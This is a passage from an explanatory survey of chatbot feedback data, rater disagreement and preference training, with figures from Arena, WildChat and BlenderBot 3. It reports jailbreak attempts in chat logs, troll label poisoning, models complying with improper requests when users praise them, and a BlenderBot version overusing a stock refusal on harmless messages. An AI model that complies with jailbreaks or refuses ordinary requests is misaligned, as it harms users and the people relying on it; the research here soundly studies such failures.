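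Singh and colleagues also estimate that 61.4% of Arena's data went to developers of closed models, 29.7% to developers of open-weight models and 8.9% to developers of fully open models. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the total, but this is close to the combined 38.6% for the two open groups. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the split is fair. Arena showed models from OpenAI and Google up to ten times as often as those from developers such as the Allen Institute for AI. The operators say they showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but showing those models more often also gave the leading companies more examples of what voters like.

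Finally, they object that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it. Of those 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open. Bradley-Terry ratings use shared opponents to compare models that were never paired directly, so removing many models makes the remaining comparisons less reliable.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025, according to LMArena (2025), models with higher scores were more likely to appear. By April 2026, models' chances of appearing were "typically uniform", except for new and leading models, and the site kept a public list of retired models. Arena (2026) also requires developers who launch a model early on the site to confirm in writing that they will release the same version. But developers may still choose a system prompt for their model, and people who download the weights might run the model without that prompt.

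The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model ranked first by removing two of 57,477 votes. They had searched for the most influential votes, and the two models competing for first place were versions of GPT-4. The result shows that the two were practically tied. This is a good reason to ignore small gaps in rating, but it doesn't show that the votes are worthless. On MT-bench, a smaller test with 80 prepared questions and expert judges, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader.

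### Written corrections

A user who is unhappy with an answer may type what was wrong with it. The chat page doesn't change, and the only record of the feedback is the user's next message. Such a message can be much more informative than a thumbs down. For example, a user who writes "Don't call my neighbour an idiot, just say he's noisy" has identified the offending words and supplied a replacement.

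Corrections can be hard to tell from new requests. "Make it harsher" might mean that the model misunderstood the first time, or that the user has changed their mind. Two of the three researchers Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled the same conversations, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on the exact kind. Corrections also come mostly from people who know the right answer and care enough to type it. Some users correct a model for being too polite, so a developer who treats every correction as an improvement may make the model more toxic.

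OpenAssistant, an open project from 2023, avoided the ambiguity by asking its roughly 13,500 contributors to write good answers themselves. Because people wrote both sides of these conversations, the dataset doesn't show what a model got wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left it out of their collection for this reason.

### Live attempts to provoke a bad answer

Testers can also look for failures on purpose. On Dynabench, a platform that Meta started and handed over to MLCommons in 2022, a person writes a text, sees the model's response immediately and tries again until the model makes a mistake. Other people then check whether it was a mistake. In one project that used this method on hate-speech classifiers, trained annotators wrote about 40,000 texts over four rounds. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round so that the next texts had to be harder.

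Having people write texts to test a model finds faults that a fixed set of prompts would miss, but it can't show how common those faults are. In one project, about 54% of the texts were hateful because people wrote them to test a classifier. The texts also target the weaknesses of one model, and another model may have different ones.

A small group of testers may keep using the same few tricks. Zheng and colleagues count 338,704 conversations from 143 people in Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, part of which comes from people trying to draw harmful answers out of a chatbot. That is more than 1,000 conversations per person, even if two versions of a conversation with different final answers count as one. Arena's early release had between two and three per person.

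### Donated chat logs

Chat logs show what people ask for when nobody has given them a task, though they contain no deliberate judgments. Zheng and colleagues released LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations that people had with 25 models on the Arena website and an earlier demo between April and August 2023. The service was free and needed no account. Visitors agreed to the release of their conversations by accepting the terms of use. The conversations come from about 210,000 IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection), and the dataset doesn't include votes.

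Zheng and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to flag unsafe messages. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% |

The rate of flagged answers in live conversations depends on users' requests as well as the model's behaviour. Vicuna 33B's rate was eight times Vicuna 13B's, mostly because its users sent flagged messages seven times as often. For every 100 conversations with a flagged user message, there were 95 with a flagged answer for Vicuna 33B and 85 for Vicuna 13B, so the two did about equally badly. Llama 2 had only 6. Zheng and colleagues compared models more fairly by giving several of them the same 50 jailbreak prompts from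 the logs. Vicuna 13B gave flagged answers to 66%, GPT-4 to 34% and Llama 2 to 16%.

Nearly half of the conversations are with Vicuna 13B because it was the site's default model. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) also points out that people came to the site to test and compare models and sent adversarial and explicit prompts early in their sessions.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is closer to everyday use. It offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, again without an account. Users had to accept an agreement on the collection and sharing of their data, then confirm it in a second message. The public dataset has 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. Just over half of the messages are in English, and the most common locations are the United States, Russia and China.

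At least one of two classifiers flagged 10.5% of the users' messages. Of the messages OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual, so the figure mostly reflects sexual content rather than insults or hatred. A few users also made many of the jailbreak attempts. One prompt for eliciting erotica appears 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users. Free access without an account may have attracted people who didn't want to make such requests under their own names.

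Researchers then decide which conversations to keep, which can greatly change the results. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) leaves out WildChat conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit. This makes sense for a study of ordinary failures, but a toxicity rate calculated from the same sample would be far too low.

A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 but has huge, irregular spikes in traffic towards the end. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 3,099 IP addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, more than 200 each. It also treats its findings on individual users with caution, since an IP address doesn't reliably identify who is typing.

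The public collections differ in how they record judgments and obtain consent:

| Collection | People | Conversations | Judgment | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 release | 13,383 | 33,000 | Vote between two answers | Terms of use |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 8,011 | Scores from 1 to 100 | Informed consent in a paid study |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | About 210,000 IP addresses | 1,000,000 | None | Terms of use |
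| WildChat | About 205,000 IP addresses | 1,039,785 | None | Agreement and second confirmation |
| ShareLM extension | Few so far | Not given separately | Thumbs up or down, optional | Terms of use, with 24 hours to delete |

### Conversations nobody else can see

A company with a closed model can randomly sample all its conversations, but no one can do this for an open-weight model, because its conversations are spread over private computers and many hosting companies. Collecting more data from the hosts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 70% of a model's use is on private computers, where 8% of answers are toxic, and 30% is on hosted services with filters, where 2% are. The true rate is 6.2%, but the hosts' logs will show 2%.

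A rating may also not identify exactly which version of the model was rated. The ShareLM extension identifies the model from the web address, which can stay the same when the page's owner changes the weights, the compression or the system prompt. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, another ranking based on votes, uses detailed version names and lists some models separately with and without extended reasoning, but these names still omit settings that can change how toxic the output is.

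Chat programs could fix this by attaching a short record of the run, including a checksum of the model's weights, to every rating. This would sacrifice some privacy. If a hospital has trained its own copy of a model, that copy's checksum is unique and would link every rating of it to the hospital. The program could send a checksum only if it matches a public file, and otherwise report "private copy". Researchers would then know that the rating was for an altered model but not which one.

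Hosts could collect more conversations than a browser extension could, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out, because users wouldn't have to install anything. Hosts could also more easily collect data from people who had given little thought to sharing it, so they should ask for consent separately from their general terms. Neither method would reach most private machines. For those, researchers could recruit a panel that represents the model's users, as far as they are known, and pay its members to share their chats.

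Shared chats can still identify people after their names are removed. WildChat replaces each IP address with a hash, a code computed from it, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could use the hashes and browser details to link one person's conversations. If one chat mentions a town and another mentions a rare illness, the two together might identify the person. Unless the hash includes a secret value, someone could also recover an IPv4 address by hashing all 4.3 billion or so possible addresses and looking for a match.

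Some questions can be answered without collecting any text. In randomised response, a standard survey method, each user's program flips a coin. If it lands heads, the program reports truthfully whether an answer was toxic, and if it lands tails, it reports yes or no at random. No single report reveals much, but the true rate p can still be worked out from the share q of reports that say yes:

q = 0.5p + 0.25, so p = 2(q − 0.25).

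The added noise increases the margin of error. With 10,000 independent reports and a true rate of 2%, the margin is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 without the noise. Matching the precision of noise-free reports would take about 39 times as many reports. Because nobody else sees the text, nobody can check whether the user or the program labelled it correctly.

### When raters disagree

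People often disagree about whether an answer is toxic, sometimes systematically, so its label can depend on who rates it. In a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, people with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African-American English as toxic.

Suppose 20% of group A and 70% of group B call a reply unsafe. If a share w of the raters comes from group B, the overall share who call it unsafe is

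0.20(1 − w) + 0.70w = 0.20 + 0.50w.

If the groups are the same size, 45% of raters label the reply "unsafe", so the majority label is "safe". If three quarters of the raters come from group B, that share rises to 57.5% and the majority label becomes "unsafe". The label changes once group B makes up more than 60% of the raters, even though the reply and people's opinions of it stay the same.

With a small panel, a reply's label depends partly on chance. Many projects use three raters per reply and take the majority, as MLCommons did for its training labels. If a project draws three raters at random from equally large groups, the majority will call this reply unsafe about 43% of the time, so a second panel could easily give the opposite label even if no rater makes a mistake.

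Publishing the distribution, such as "45% unsafe", shows that people disagree about the reply and lets a developer decide how much objection is too much for a particular product. But a single overall percentage hides differences between the groups, since it would also be 45% if 45% of each group had judged the reply unsafe. A school with many pupils from group B would need separate figures for each group to see that most of those pupils would probably object.

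Such figures need many raters. With 20 people from group B, the margin of error around 70% is about 20 percentage points, and with 100 it is still 9. In 2023, Google researchers and others released DICES, a dataset built for this kind of analysis. One part has 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, each rated for safety by 123 people in the United States. Another has 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people in the United States and India. The dataset includes the individual ratings and the raters' demographic details, so users can recalculate the results for a different mix of people.

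Hartmann and colleagues want any replacement for Perspective to keep a record of disagreement, but they also warn that publishing details about raters risks their privacy. A colleague may be able to recognise a rater from their age, ethnicity and location, and then see everything they did or didn't find offensive. Publishing only totals for large groups reduces this risk, but it also hides differences within the groups. Some disagreement also comes from carelessness or unclear instructions. Asking people to rate a few replies twice helps to separate this from real differences of opinion, which should mostly persist.

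### The people who read the text

People have to read toxic answers to label them. In January 2023, *TIME* reported that workers in Kenya had labelled graphic descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, through the outsourcing company Sama, for about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Their labels helped build a filter that protected other people from such text. The four workers *TIME* interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred.

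Measuring disagreement properly exposes raters to more toxic text. If three people rate each of 1,000 toxic replies, that makes 3,000 readings, and with 100 people per reply it makes 100,000. Starting with five raters per reply and adding more where they disagree would cost less and reduce this exposure. The design should also add raters for a random sample of the other replies, since five people from the same group may all accept a reply that another group would find offensive.

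Employers can warn people what kind of text to expect, limit the hours they spend on it, and pay for counselling. They should also let workers skip an item or leave the project without losing pay, because consent means little if refusing costs someone their income. But if the people most hurt by a slur are the most likely to skip it, the remaining ratings will make it look milder, so the record should show how many people skipped each item and, where privacy allows, which groups they came from.

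Volunteers on public chat sites have less protection. Someone who votes between two anonymous models can't know in advance what either will write, and usually has no employer to turn to if an answer is abusive.

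## Training on feedback, and what it does to toxic output

A vote or a correction changes a model only if someone trains the model on it. Developers can do this in several ways, all of which raise the probability of answers that people seemed to like, including insults, and lower the probability of answers they seemed to dislike.

### From a preference to a change in the weights

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers, with a record of which answer a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, which Arena uses to rank whole models, also works for single answers. Let r(x, y) be the reward, a number for how good answer y is as a reply to prompt x. The chance that a person prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ is

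P = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model like the one Meta trained for Llama 2. It works directly on the chat model's own probabilities and lowers this loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = −log σ(β [log(π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))])

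- x is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, writes answer y to prompt x.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before the training.
- β is a positive number that sets how much a given departure from the frozen copy counts.
- log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the same curve as above.

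Suppose the two log-ratios have reached +1 and −1. The model is now about 2.7 times as likely as the frozen copy to write the preferred answer, and the frozen copy is about 2.7 times as likely as the model to write the rejected one. With β = 0.1,

margin = 0.1 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.2

loss = −log σ(0.2) ≈ −log 0.55 ≈ 0.60.

Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, so the loss has fallen only a little. Further training will keep widening the gap between the two log-ratios, which would have to differ by more than 22 instead of 2 for the loss to reach 0.1. With a larger β, a smaller gap lowers the loss by the same amount, which keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

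The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so −1 and −3 give the same loss as +1 and −1. A model can therefore learn to avoid a rejected insult while also becoming less likely to write the polite answer, as long as the insult's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to other answers, which nobody has judged.

The formula also has no term for harm, so training with it makes insults more likely whenever the developer marks a harsher answer as preferred.

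### Finding feedback in chat logs

Most people who chat with a model never vote, so researchers look for judgments in what users type next. Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat and labelled every user message after the first in each. They distinguished praise from four kinds of complaint: repeating the request in other words, pointing out that the answer is wrong, explaining how to correct it, and asking for something the answer left out.

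By this definition feedback is very common. It appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 30 of 34 in WildChat, and in 109 of 111 messages from the fifth onwards. Nearly all of it was negative. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat and reported lower figures, with 26.5% being new attempts at a request with some feedback and 1.25% being praise. Even that paper's definition is broad. One of its examples of feedback, which many readers would call a new question, asks how different social classes in a fictional world see the wearing of a hood, after an earlier question about what the hood means there.

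Training needs tens of thousands of labels, so Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to do the work. On short extracts it correctly decided whether a message contained feedback 81% of the time, but on whole conversations it managed only 42%. It found 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of those it flagged really contained some. (With three labels instead of two, the reported accuracy on whole conversations is higher, at 55%. That should be impossible if both figures come from the same verdicts, so the exact accuracy is uncertain.)

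Praise was especially hard to detect. Only 26% of the messages that GPT-4o mini labelled as praise were praise according to the human labels, and it missed about two thirds of the real cases. An older prompt from Don-Yehiya and colleagues did worse overall but much better on praise, with 70% of its praise labels correct.

### Why rewarding praise can raise harmful output

Liu and colleagues then used Perspective to score 6,000 user prompts. From each dataset, they took 1,000 that had drawn praise, 1,000 that had drawn complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. In both datasets, the prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones. This fits their finding that users praise models for answering improper requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to jailbreak the model, and their praise encouraged it to continue.

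In a hypothetical example, a model gives 100,000 answers, and the developer rewards the ones users praise in training. In 1,500 answers the model complies with an improper request, in another 1,500 it refuses one, and in the other 97,000 it answers ordinary requests. Users praise 4% of the improper answers, 1% of the ordinary ones and none of the refusals. That makes 60 praised improper answers and 970 praised ordinary ones, so improper answers are 1.5% of all answers but 5.8% of the rewarded ones.

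The bigger problem is that all 60 praised answers to improper requests complied, so a model trained on praise gets no examples of refusing such requests. Adding more praised recipes and travel plans would not correct this.

Complaints could push in the same direction. A user whose request the model refuses may rephrase it, and a labeller would count the new message as a complaint about the refusal. If the model then complies, a developer could record the refusal as the rejected answer and the compliance as the preferred one. This probably had little effect in the two datasets, because fewer than 3% of answers were refusals, and refusals were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. It would matter more for a model that refuses often.

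The evidence that rewarding praise raises harmful output is indirect. The toxicity scores describe users' prompts, not the models' answers, and Liu and colleagues did not test any of their trained models for toxicity. The difference in scores was small, though errors in detecting praise may have hidden a larger one. If three quarters of the "praise" was really a random mix of other messages, the true difference would be about four times the measured one. If GPT-4o mini instead tended to mistake the coaxing in jailbreak attempts for praise, the true difference could be smaller than the measured one. The argument about one-sided examples is convincing, but it is not known how much such examples raise a violation rate.

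Praise doesn't always come from such users either. In WildChat, the prompts that drew praise were on average slightly better written and more demanding than random ones, with a quality score of 0.331 against 0.314. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the prompts that drew praise were much worse than random ones (0.181 against 0.311), perhaps because so many people came to that site to test models.

### What training on chat logs achieved

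Because of these doubts about praise, Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o mini write new answers to 20,000 prompts at a time, then trained two small open-weight models to imitate those answers. In one version they gave GPT-4o mini the user's complaint, and in the others they gave it only the original request. They also tried KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, by marking praised answers as good and answers that drew complaints as bad.

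These are the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench uses short prepared questions, and WildBench uses longer and harder requests from real users.

| Training | Vicuna 7B: MT-Bench / WildBench | Mistral 7B: MT-Bench / WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 / 26.0 | 3.09 / −19.0 |
| Praise as good, complaints as bad (KTO) | 6.15 / 24.3 | 5.08 / 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 / 28.7 | 5.96 / 56.2 |
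| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 / 28.0 | 5.77 / 51.7 |
| New answers that took the complaint into account | 6.86 / 23.4 | 6.32 / 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions but much worse scores on the real requests in WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. Much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since training on its new answers to random prompts helped a great deal even without feedback.

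Jin and colleagues had more success with a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. Both versions of the method start with a persona, a short summary of how a user likes to be answered, drawn from that user's past conversations. In the first version, Llama 3.1 8B rewrites an answer in response to the user's complaint, and DPO treats the rewrite as preferred and the original as rejected. The second version is for requests without a follow-up. Llama writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the preferred and rejected pair.

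To test the trained models, the researchers held back the last five conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 judged, as each user might, whether each model's answer was better than ChatGPT's original answer. The untrained Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons, the version trained on rewrites won 52.0% and the version trained on persona-based rewards won 51.3%. A version trained on rewrites made without the user's complaint won 46.3%, so the content of the feedback accounts for less than a third of the gain from training on rewrites. In a smaller check, ten people preferred the trained models' answers to the untrained Llama's 73% to 74% of the time.

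To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama fill in the answers. The training pairs therefore use complaints about ChatGPT's answers as if they were about Llama's.

Jin and colleagues did not measure toxicity, compliance with harmful requests or over-refusal. Their only explicit safeguard is a line in the rewriting instructions telling the model to stay within safety and ethical guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise. The persona could weaken this safeguard, because if a summary records that someone enjoys cruel jokes, a reward model that reads it may well score the cruellest joke highest.

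A more recent method needs neither pairs nor a reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, let the model read the user's next message and then reconsider its own answer one token at a time. Each token gets a score,

Aᵢ = log π_θ(yᵢ | x, o, y before i) − log π_θ(yᵢ | x, y before i),

where yᵢ is the token at position i, "y before i" is the answer up to that point and o is the user's next message. Suppose a draft email opens with "Hey", which the model gave a probability of 30%. If the user then asks for a formal tone and the probability drops to 3%, the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails.

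This method raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, from 49.3% to 51.9% when it used 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for their feedback. With randomly chosen conversations, the score rose to 50.7%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the logs, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9%.

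The main benchmarks in that paper cover instructions, maths, coding, writing and general knowledge, but not toxicity or refusals. In the examples shown, the scores stayed close to zero when the next message was unrelated to the answer, so a change of subject does little damage. But a request to make an insult crueller is closely related to the answer and should produce a strong signal. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish well-meant from hostile feedback, and suggest giving the model written principles for interpreting the next message.

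### One batch or repeated rounds

All these experiments with real users trained models on stored logs. A developer can instead release a model, collect feedback on it, train it on that feedback, and release it again. Each round's feedback then concerns the current model's faults, whereas users in WildChat were reacting to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the developer needs enough users to learn from.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested continual learning with simulated users. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked short, casual answers, and Qwen3-4B updated its weights during the conversations. After 50 interactions, its answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Qwen3-8B also judged the answers, and a simulated user with fixed preferences is much more consistent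 than a real one. Still, such fast adaptation is a reason for caution if many people share the model, because one persistent user might change it for everyone.

Small effects can also add up over several rounds. Suppose each round multiplies the odds of a toxic answer by 1.3. A rate of 2% then rises to 2.6% after one round and 7.0% after five. A test with 1,000 prompts would probably miss the first increase, so a developer should compare each new version with the original model as well as with the previous version.

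### BlenderBot 3 and its hostile users

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022 and planned to retrain it in rounds, using large batches of user feedback rather than updating it after every conversation. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with up to 175 billion parameters and downloadable weights. Users could give each message a thumbs up or down, and after a thumbs down they could choose a reason, such as "Rude / Inappropriate". The paper reports that retraining on feedback from earlier rounds improved the model further, but this was in a study with paid workers, not on the public website.

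Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 26% met that definition. Paid raters judged 23.0% of users' messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 4.8% in the others. For the chatbot's messages, the rates were 2.4% and 0.6%.

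Users' ratings measured this problem poorly. Users marked about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate, while the raters estimated the true share at 1.1%. When three raters reviewed each of the 2,272 messages that users had marked this way, a majority judged 45.8% of the messages to be good. Some of these users may have been trying to mislead the model, but others may have had stricter standards than the raters.

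### Filtering out misleading feedback

Hostile users tend to be hostile repeatedly, which developers can use to find them. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this idea on a small classifier that learns to separate safe from unsafe messages. They simulated about 20 users with roughly ten labelled messages each. Half of the users were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

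Their best filter first splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and uses that model to predict the labels in the part left out. It then removes every user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often. Finally, it removes any remaining labels that disagree.

| Filter | Error, no trolls | Error, half trolls | Error, half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
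| Single labels only | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Whole users only | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Whole users, then single labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter removed most of the damage from ordinary trolls and did little harm when there were no trolls. It failed against "gaslight" trolls, who send only unsafe messages, word them to be hard to recognise, and label them all safe. The training data contains no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the model that checks the labels learns to classify them as safe too.

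People who send only improper requests and praise the model for complying would leave a similar pattern in the data. Many of them would sincerely prefer the harmful answer, so a filter for dishonest labels wouldn't catch their feedback. Such a filter therefore can't replace a separate judgment of whether the answer is harmful.

Gains were also smaller on real feedback. When Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from BlenderBot 3 users, removing suspicious users raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%, and its accuracy on safe and unsafe messages from 79.4% to 79.7%. Labels from paid raters raised these figures much more, to 88.8% and 90.4%.

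Jin and colleagues filtered for quality instead. They discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer, and pairs that seemed to come from unclear prompts. Training on rewrites improved the win rate by 23.4 percentage points with these filters and by 2.5 without them. This is strong evidence that raw feedback needs cleaning, but it doesn't show that the filters removed toxic examples, because the reward model scored how well an answer suited the user.

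A simpler defence is to limit how much any one user contributes. Suppose 990 users give 5 ratings each and 10 users give 500 each. Those 10 users supply just over half of the 9,950 ratings. If the developer keeps at most 10 ratings per user, the share from those 10 falls to about 2%. Jin and colleagues left out users with more than 100 conversations, mainly because many seemed to be bots. They also found that training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount from 10, so a limit may improve quality as well as safety. But a limit works only if the developer can tell users apart, and on a site without accounts one person can pose as many users.

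### Separate safety labels and their cost

Judging safety separately from quality was the most effective defence in the BlenderBot work. When Xu and colleagues added existing collections of safe and unsafe messages to the reward model's training data, its accuracy rose to 98.2% on safety and fell only slightly, to 87.5%, on general quality.

They then trained a version of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion parameters on the chatbot's past messages, which the reward model had labelled as good or bad. The new version learned to imitate the good messages and, through a method called the Cringe loss, to avoid the bad ones. The Cringe loss lowers the probability of each token in a bad message relative to another token to which the model assigns a high probability. For safety, the researchers added examples in which the chatbot answers an unsafe conversation with a stock reply that says the subject is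 sensitive and suggests another.

| Training | Replies the reward model rates good | Safe replies, ordinary conversations | Safe replies, most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Good and bad messages | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| The same, plus unsafe messages as bad examples | 71.3% | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| The same as row 2, plus one stock reply | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
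| The same as row 2, plus varied stock replies | 87.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| The same as row 5, plus stock replies as bad examples in safe conversations | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

Training on good and bad messages alone made the replies better but not safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell by 4.4 percentage points. All the safety figures are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 conversations per level. With samples of that size, the fall could be due to chance. Still, the result shows that a model can get better feedback on average without becoming safer when users provoke it.

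Adding a stock reply nearly eliminated unsafe replies but made conversations much worse, because the model used it too often, even in response to harmless messages. The safety columns don't show this problem because the stock reply changes the subject, which is always safe. Teaching the model when not to use the stock reply restored conversation quality with almost no loss of safety. Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones in the training data may help chat models in the same way.

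These figures come closest in this work to measuring the trade-off between toxicity and over-refusal, but they have limits. The reward model that rated the replies had also labelled the training data, so its ratings are probably biased towards the models it helped to train. The test conversations came from the same website as the training data, and other kinds of provocation might elicit toxic replies more effectively. A fall in quality is only an indirect sign of over-refusal. A direct measure would have counted how often each version gave the stock reply to harmless messages about sensitive subjects.

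## Testing whether a model acts on feedback

The BlenderBot 3 experiments compared retrained versions of a chatbot on later conversations. A user who objects to an answer usually wants something sooner, which is a better answer in the same conversation. Whether a model acts on feedback is therefore three questions, and each needs its own comparison:

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Does the model correct itself within the conversation? | Its next answer with and without the feedback |
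| Does it behave better in later conversations after training? | The model before and after training, on new prompts that don't contain the feedback |
| Do unrelated answers get worse? | The same two versions, on requests that the feedback had nothing to do with |

A model's weights don't change during an ordinary conversation. The model responds to an objection only because the software includes earlier messages in the prompt, so the model can stop using a slur when a user objects and use it again in the next chat. Training can make the correction last, but a model trained on complaints about slurs might also start refusing to discuss the people those slurs target.

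### The paired test

To test correction within a conversation, a tester has the model revise the same faulty answer twice. One prompt contains the request, the answer and the user's feedback, and the other leaves out the feedback. The tester then checks both revisions for the fault:

gain = share fixed with feedback − share fixed without feedback.

The test needs a control in which the model revises its answer without feedback, because models often fix a fault when merely asked for a better answer, especially when the fault is toxic language. In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an instruction to make the text less toxic, with no feedback, lowered the toxicity score of Qwen2.5 7B's output from 0.573 to 0.191 in one round. Further rounds lowered it only to 0.154. Without the control, a tester would attribute such a drop to the user's complaint,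 when a general instruction can produce it.

Both prompts should also contain the old answer. The control prompts used by Liu and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues left out the old answer as well as the complaint, so part of any difference may come from the old answer rather than the complaint.

### Planted errors and real complaints

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, ran the paired test on two kinds of data. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard requests, such as maths and programming problems, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty versions of each. Gemini reversed a cause and its effect, removed a crucial detail, swapped a name or number, or inverted a logical condition. In one example of a missing detail, a database command deletes all users instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini also wrote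 short user messages explaining how to fix each error. People who checked 64 of the altered answers agreed that 92% were wrong.

The other data came from real conversations in the ShareLM collection. A model picked out complaints, and Gemini kept the 48% that, if addressed, would improve the answer for anyone with the same question. This excluded personal wishes, such as a request to make a recipe vegan. The test used 1,000 examples.

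Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller open-weight Qwen3-8B revised the answers. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision addressed the feedback. A smaller trial with about 400 planted errors used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b.

| Data | Reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Gain, in points | Gain as a share of faults left without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
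| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 | 68% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 31.6 | 62% |
| Planted errors | gpt-oss-20b | 48.5% | 54.7% | 6.2 | 12% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 19 | 63% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 27 | 36% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the smaller model, Qwen, benefits far more from feedback than the larger one, Gemini, which is true in percentage points. But Qwen also leaves more faults to fix, and as a share of those faults, its gain is slightly smaller than Gemini's on planted errors and much smaller on real complaints. The result for gpt-oss-20b also suggests that some models make little use of feedback even when it contains the solution.

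Qwen's exact rates on planted errors are uncertain. The figures above come from one of the paper's tables, but its text gives 42.7% and 77.9%. The paper also reports 574 cases that Qwen fixed only with feedback, but a gain of 31.6 points on 2,000 answers would require at least 632.

Qwen fixed more of the planted errors when the feedback was more detailed. It fixed 80.8% when the user explained the solution, 65.9% when the user only described the problem, and 59.5% when the user just said the answer was wrong. About a third of the full gain came without any information about what the error was. A third revision, made after a bare "that's wrong", would help separate the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of knowing that there is an error.

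### Why a judge can prefer the uncorrected answer

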